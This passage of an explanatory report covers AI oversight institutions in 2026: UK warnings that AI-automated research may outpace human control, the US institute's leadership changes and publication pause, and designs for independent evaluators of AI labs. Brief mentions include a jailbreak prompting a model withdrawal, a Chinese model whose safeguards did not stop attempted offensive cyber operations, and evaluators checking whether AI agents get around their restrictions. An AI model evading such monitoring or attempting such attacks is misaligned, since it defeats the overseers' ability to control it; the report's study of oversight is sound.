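Others drew harsher conclusions. In a PoliticsHome article on 23 October, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee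 calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs praised the institute's expertise but wanted a separate regulator to hold the legal powers.

### The November letter

Eleven days after the MPs' report, the institute's two directors sent Burnham a letter about the use of AI to build more capable AI. It was much starker than the one in September. Burnham asked them to publish it, and *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) appeared on 30 November.

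The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

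Much of their evidence came from the labs. Inc. Russia reports that in August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog, adds that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. That is far more than people could supervise individually.

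The danger exists even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and errors that slip through could affect the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The directors also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data and models' difficulty with ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' internal estimates.

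Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to a committee of senior MPs that afternoon. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The letter clearly reached Burnham, and the government was using its wording within a day. A recent cyberattack, which he said had used AI tools, also influenced him. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the Prime Minister "truly exercised". His first measures were mostly diplomatic and placed little burden on the developers.

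The institute's usual method is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release. According to the letter, this may happen months after a lab has begun to use the model for research, or never if the lab keeps it in-house. The directors planned to publish voluntary draft standards within weeks on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research.

Anthropic's own openness had limits. It had given METR, a non-profit, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and the company broadly agreed. When Byrne asked about the passages missing from METR's report, White said they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The company would not show them to the committee, and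 White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

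## What happened to the safety institute inside the US government?

In 2026 the US institute lost two directors in about three months, and White House officials restricted what it could publish. The government also took its most drastic action yet against an AI model without giving much weight to the institute's tests. The institute's staff kept testing models throughout, but it became harder for anyone outside the government to learn the results.

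### Why a standards agency

The Biden administration created the institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. NIST already wrote cybersecurity standards and had published a framework for managing AI risks. Companies were used to taking its technical advice and had little reason to fear it, because it isn't a regulator. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd calls its AI experts "a trusted resource" for American developers (Budd 2026).

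This reputation helped the institute get access to models. The institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce was still growing in May 2026.

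The institute had these connections but no legal authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out that nobody in the federal government or at a frontier lab had to listen to its experts. Congress had not written the institute's duties into law, so a new administration could change them at will.

The institute was short of money from the start. In early 2024 VentureBeat reported that nobody had explained where its funding would come from, and that NIST itself was known to be underfunded on a budget of just over $1.6 billion. Congress then provided up to $10 million, about 0.6% of NIST's budget, and set the same limit for 2026. Transformer puts the institute's 2026 funds at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That probably explains why Transformer reports that the British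 institute has almost six times as much money as the US one, while the Associated Press reports eight times as much.

Transformer also compared the two institutes' contributions to the safety reports that companies publish with their models. The reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The US institute may have reported flaws privately, and companies could not publish classified findings. Even so, a gap like this would be expected because the British institute had three times the staff.

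### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed the hiring, and VentureBeat traced the choice to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

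The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say whether they worked at NIST. It reported threats to resign, not resignations. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the staff's opposition "rumors" and the VentureBeat report controversial. The department appointed Christiano in April 2024, and he was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

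Some NIST scientists may well have been uneasy. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "highly grounded" measurement research, whereas the new institute would have to test for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, but he also considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that President Biden had assigned to the institute.

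Some members of Congress were already suspicious of effective altruism. In December 2023 members of both parties on the House Science Committee complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without announcing a competition. One grant might have gone to RAND, a think tank with links to the movement.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described Christiano's job in terms a measurement scientist could accept. He would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered to national security. This description turned a concern that many scientists had regarded as speculation into a matter of testing, an example of what Gieryn called boundary work. The announcement listed Christiano's time at OpenAI among his qualifications.

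### The institute under Trump

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited to the summit. Axios (2025) then reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, and an institute only 15 months old was bound to have many. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that abolishing the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

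The administration kept the institute but changed its name and some of its work. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration directed the institute to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. For a while, both safety researchers and the White House could support this work.

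### Collin Burns's four days

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes the public quarrels and lawsuits that followed. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, to lead the institute. He left four days into the job. MeriTalk, summarising a Washington Post account, said officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

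The Commerce Department gave a different version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

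The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most new employees are still onboarding on their fourth day, so Burns could have started the job without finishing the paperwork. But the department gave no reason for reversing its decision, and the Post's explanation fits the timing. Anthropic was Burns's most recent employer, so the people who picked him almost certainly knew he had worked there. Most likely, the White House objected to a background that the Commerce Department had accepted.

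Officials were warier of Anthropic's former staff than of its products. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was using Mythos at the time, when only about 40 organisations had access.

### When and why publication stopped

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. The institute was not among them, although testing frontier models was already its main job. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. CISA was a weak substitute for the institute. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan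 Center, a legal think tank.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

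It is reasonable to keep some of this work secret, and the British institute does so too. But a broad comparison of two countries' models gives an attacker little help, and the US institute had also been publishing such comparisons.

The pause was also incomplete. Budd's letter lists two earlier reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the more recent one. The institute then released at least two more assessments of Chinese models in July, NIST (2026) and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All the models in the table, except possibly some of the earliest, are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

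| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Significant security vulnerabilities |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The most capable Chinese model the institute had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American ones |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Possibly harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations |

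The July reports do not look like propaganda, because a tester who wanted only to discredit Chinese technology would probably have left out the favourable finding about GLM-5.2. But Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cites reporting that the institute had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The administration had asked for that research a year earlier, so it is hard to see a simple political motive for dropping it.

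By 8 November, the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Officials most likely restricted publication in June, allowed some reports on Chinese models in July, and later let those lapse too.

### Decisions made elsewhere

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department restored Mythos to some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Five Democratic senators described the sequence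 in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The order showed that the US government could force a company to withdraw a model. But that power came from export controls, and the institute had little say in their use, even though it belonged to the department that administers them. According to Transformer, the institute's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. The tests appear to have had little influence on the outcome.

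People with better access to the president had more influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. While Fall was holding technical meetings, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

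In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the institute. The institute could still have contributed through the department, but its omission is notable because AI models had become very good at finding such vulnerabilities, and measuring that ability was one of its specialities.

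Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring as "the next Director". Khanna's letter refers to public reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but NDTV reported that the administration had given no reason for Fall's departure. The evidence that the White House forced him out is much weaker than it is for Burns.

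Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the institute. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November.

### Friends in Congress and at OpenAI

The institute had support from both parties. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law, with an authorised budget of $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

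Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, the next day. He supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help companies and outside researchers find weaknesses and avoid unsafe models. In August the five Democratic senators asked which officials were responsible for judging models and what part the institute played. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of the institute's leaders, the block on its reports and the disappearance from its website of details about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The department had deleted those details in May, the same month it announced the agreements.

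OpenAI also called for a stronger institute in the week before the Journal reported the pause, so it was probably not responding to the pause. Its support may have been partly self-interested. A federal tester that cannot block a release is a modest burden for a frontier lab, and a respected one could weaken the case for stricter state laws. Obernolte's wider draft bill, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine a permanent institute with limits on many state AI laws.

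Support from a lab, a House committee and senators of both parties did not get the reports published. Congress can give the institute a legal basis and more money, but until it passes a law, the administration decides what the institute's staff may do. The institute's many defenders did not control it, so its situation differed from that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had lacked defenders in the Congress that controlled it.

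### Closer to the president

In October the administration made plans to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to decisions about AI. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

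In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November, two former government officials said that officials at the institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise technical judgments, or alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an altered finding, but the fear has a basis. Cairncross had already helped stop the institute's reports, and under the October plan he would supervise some of its leaders. Staff had also seen one director lose the job after four days, which would give them good reason to avoid displeasing the White House.

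Other people saw an opportunity. The institute had played only a marginal role in the Mythos decision and no part in Gold Eagle, and officials who work near the president can get their views heard more easily. They might also get a larger budget. Jade Leung's two jobs gave Britain's institute direct access to the Prime Minister, which offers some support for this view.

But that access did not stop the British institute from publishing its findings. When the Associated Press examined the US institute in November, the institute had no permanent director, had published no new research and still received $10 million a year. There was already documented evidence that the White House controlled publication, but the benefits of closeness were still only hoped for. The US institute might become more influential in private. Bessent or Clayton, the intelligence director whom Trump had put in charge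 of AI policy in October, could act on a classified warning, but the public would have to trust that they had. That falls short of Jasanoff's "serviceable truth", which must also reassure the people at risk.

Closeness to particular officials can also be lost when those officials leave. Later in November the White House removed Cairncross and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. The institute's officials thus lost one of their two intended supervisors within about six weeks of the planned move. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

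### Political control without industry capture

Political officials decided who could lead the US institute and what it could publish. This differs from regulatory capture in the usual sense, where an overseer starts to favour the companies it oversees. The best-documented intervention was the removal of Burns, who had ties to a frontier lab, and OpenAI wanted the institute to become stronger.

Industry still had influence through other routes. Amazon took its worries to a Cabinet secretary. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the investors who had shaped Trump's early AI policy, worked inside the White House, and Transformer lists several business leaders among those competing to influence the president over Mythos. Companies with that kind of access had little need to capture a $10 million testing office. They may also have benefited from the pause in publication, even if officials acted only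 for security reasons, because a lab with a poor test result is better off when the government keeps it secret.

In 2024 the Commerce Department presented Christiano's work at OpenAI as a reason to hire him, and the reported objections concerned his links to effective altruism. But in 2026 Burns seems to have lost the directorship because he had worked at Anthropic. Christiano kept his post, which suggests that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular, not to lab experience in general. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Christiano joined the government before the quarrel with Anthropic began and was not the institute's director.

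Conservative media had been looking at Anthropic's connections before Burns's removal. On 17 April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden adviser, Jason Matheny, had hired staff who pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some called this a conflict of interest.

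A director who had just left Anthropic would have had to judge its models and its competitors' models, and might have unintentionally favoured former colleagues. Governments have standard ways to manage such conflicts of interest. They can keep an official out of decisions about a former employer, and officials can sell their shares, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain. In Burns's case, the Commerce Department did not publicly mention a conflict of interest or any attempt to manage one.

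The two men who led the institute after Burns were Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, and Raman, who had been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Both backgrounds are reasonable preparation for managing a scientific agency. But relatively few people have worked directly on frontier models, and most of them learned to do so at a handful of companies. If a quarrel with one company can disqualify its former employees, the government will have fewer experts to choose from, and researchers who hope to enter public service will have to guess which employer the next administration will dislike.

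## Do the people who test the models depend on the companies that make them?

Political officials caused most of the US institute's troubles in 2026, but testers everywhere also depend on the companies. Some testers work for governments and others for third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside labs and government that test models or check labs' safety claims. All of them need labs to give them access to unreleased models. Many also rely on labs for money, information or permission to publish, and some will later want to work for one.

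Third-party evaluators were a small and little-known group until September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most are non-profits and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. After the summer's security incidents, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the voluntary accord that both men then signed with President Trump and the heads of xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord includes the use of internal and external safety auditors.

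*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. If the deadline rests only on the accord, a company could miss it without breaking any law.

### Capture theory applied to testing

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal AI & Society, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for one form of regulatory capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the paper's reasons are that the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power.

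These conditions plausibly make capture easier. Officials who cannot judge a technical claim have to ask the companies, and few politicians want to oppose a rule presented as protection from catastrophe. A handful of rich firms can also organise more easily than the many small developers who might bear the cost. The paper warns that captured rules could entrench the largest companies and shut out smaller ones, and finds existing proposals for preventing this inadequate.

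R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a related argument using the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. The name comes from laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their illegal sales. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

Other researchers worry more about rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and nine named information management. These figures reflect what experts suspect, which may differ from what companies do.

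*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* compared 100 news articles with 27 known patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases that fit. The articles come from around four events (the EU AI Act negotiations and three global summits), when lobbying and press attention were both probably unusually high. The total is therefore weak evidence of how common capture is the rest of the time.

A theory that can explain both strict and weak rules fits almost any outcome, so it needs a more specific prediction. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, provides one test. According to amuse on X's newsletter commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require developers to hire licensed organisations for continuing assessments only if they have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development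 over three years. Start-ups would avoid the burden that the AI & Society paper warns of.

According to the commentary, the market for assessors poses more danger. If only a few firms hold licences, a developer may wait months for an appointment. The bill would require a government watchdog to review that market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence.

The same commentary cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the bill. A rival approach, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would require the government to review the most advanced models itself. OpenAI may sincerely prefer specialist assessors, but a lab also has an obvious reason to favour testers it can hire over government reviewers. A company could then capture testing by choosing a lenient or incurious tester, without changing any law.

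### Three designs for outside testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that auditors examine a whole company instead of one model at a time. They would look at non-public evidence, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would then judge whether the company's safety claims were true and whether its practices met its own policies, the law and the best standards in the industry.

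Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels". At level one, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level two, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading labs, they see more for themselves. At level four they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods for levels three and four. Because a company may change its models within days, an audit's conclusions would lapse once its main assumptions no longer held. Several of the proposal's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organizations that might carry out such audits.

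In September, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) followed with a plan, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for evaluators to work inside a company's offices. They would have about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. They would continuously check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned throughout their development. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or, if that failed, to a government body.

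The November proposal came from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under their plan, an assessment would go through these steps:

1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify, and for what kinds of work.
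2. A separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from companies and assigns an evaluator.
3. Before testing starts, the evaluator records the question, the methods and the evidence needed.
4. A company that objects to a request for information must suggest an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The evaluator reports what passed, what failed and what was impossible to assess.
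6. The company responds, and the evaluator retests anything it has changed.

| Design | What the testers examine | Who settles the terms | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | A company's safety claims and practices as a whole | Auditor and company, under standard terms | Current practice reaches the lowest of four levels |
| Embedded assessments | Live internal systems, staff and documents | Evaluator and company, in advance | Two short assessments, then wider agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
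| IVOs | A particular system in a particular use | An oversight body, with binding arbitration | A voluntary scheme in California and a pilot in Connecticut |

The designs overlap, and an IVO could embed its staff in a lab. Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of what their version needs doesn't exist, including any body that could certify evaluators. A draft bill by Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would nonetheless have the US institute license IVOs, according to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it gets now.

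### Access to models

A tester who needs a company's consent to see its next model has a reason not to annoy the company over the current one. Without lying, the tester might word a result gently, drop a test the company dislikes or accept a week for work that needs a month, and consider each concession worth making to stay involved.

Britain's institute has no legal right of access to the models it tests, and a White House request interrupted its early access for 17 days in autumn 2026. Third-party evaluators have also had access too limited to be of much use. Kalkar and colleagues cite research in which developers held back details of their models and demanded results extremely quickly.

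The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had similar limits. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

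On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but found that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise.

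If the law required developers to grant access, testers would not have to rely on the companies' goodwill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed one of the broadest such requirements. Their bill would make developers give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, and would fine them for each day they refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Illinois has already passed a narrower law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

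The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, goes further than the other current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released publicly. Two competing bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) for testing, as Hashim and colleagues point out. SAFE would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. It would also include civil penalties and let states pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

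Government evaluators would not need the lab to invite or pay them. But they would work for an administration, which could restrict them as the White House has restricted the US institute. The draft's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate the British institute measured early in 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow at least twelvefold in that time.

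Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the draft gives auditors better access to information than FRONTIER does. But he also thinks the access clause has problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A company could cite those problems to challenge the access requirement in court, and testers might have to wait for the outcome.

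### Money

Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI evaluation will repeat the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis if AI labs go on choosing and paying their own evaluators. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors trusted the ratings and bought securities that depended on risky mortgages.

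Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

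In October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet this standard because it is so large. But it could lose more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic, and a team inside Accenture might feel that pressure even if the firm could afford the loss. There is no evidence that its evaluators have been lenient, though their work had only just begun.

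Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a lab can't threaten their budgets directly. But an institute's parent department may want the labs' help with economic growth, as Britain's does.

Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This simple safeguard would stop a lab from paying a bonus for a pass, but the lab could still replace a strict evaluator with an easier one at the end of the contract, which was the problem with the rating agencies.

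The pooled fund in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would take that choice away. Companies would have to pay in advance, on a sliding scale, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. They borrow much of this from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects its fees under federal law.

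They also want to stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. That could force Apollo Research, which offers a monitoring product called Watcher, to choose between selling it to a lab and evaluating that lab.

A pooled fund needs legislation, since voluntary funding leaves the payer in control. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, gets its money through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on the company to add more. A compulsory fund would be safer, although a few giant labs would probably supply most of its income and could lobby Congress over the fees. Independent work can also arrive late, as it did at the Health Effects Institute, another proposed model.

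*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify labs. A lab that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition might produce better and cheaper methods, but it could also lead the bodies to compete by being lenient. The proposal includes safeguards against this, which would have to be strong because certification would be worth a great deal to a lab facing lawsuits.

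### Movement of staff

A tester who hopes to join a lab may avoid making enemies there, and one who used to work at a lab may trust former colleagues too readily. Shared assumptions are harder to notice than these career ties. Two people who learned the same methods from the same teachers may overlook the same flaw, even if neither has any interest in protecting the company.

The shortage of independent testers makes some overlap with the labs inevitable. Most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees, including similar ideas about which AI risks matter. They warn of an ideological "monoculture",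 a word Shazeda Ahmed also used for the wider AI safety community.

Government institutes also recruit from this group, as the US institute did with Paul Christiano. British testers on a "tour of duty" may later work for a lab.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, during which people could not move between labs and auditors. Kalkar and colleagues also support a rule that evaluators step aside if they or close relatives own shares in the company under review. Neither rule affects friendships or shared beliefs. The share rule is easy to apply, but a cooling-off period has greater drawbacks. Labs now release models so often that a specialist who spends a year away from them may lose much of the knowledge that made them useful. A small non-profit could also struggle to hire anyone who would have to give up a lab salary afterwards.

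Charnock and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods for a different purpose, to keep evaluators from taking a lab's secrets to its competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that labs have discussed a stricter version, which would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it could also tie evaluators more closely to one company and prevent the same person from comparing two. A cooling-off period meant to protect independence should mainly restrict moves between testing and industry, rather than the moves between companies that a secrecy rule restricts.

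Excluding everyone with lab experience would leave too few competent testers, though in theory it would be the safest rule. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. A tester who has never trained a large model may not know where engineers take shortcuts or which results are suspiciously good. It seems more practical to mix former lab staff with people from other fields, and to train more evaluators outside the companies. The training would help less in the short term because it takes years.

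### Control of information

A company knows how it trained a model, what went wrong along the way and which employees were worried. A tester who receives only the finished model, or only documents the company has selected, can work carefully and still reach a reassuring conclusion that the missing material would overturn. Kalkar and colleagues quote someone who described this kind of evaluation as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

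The British institute works under this limit, both in its tests and in the estimates behind its November warning to the Prime Minister.

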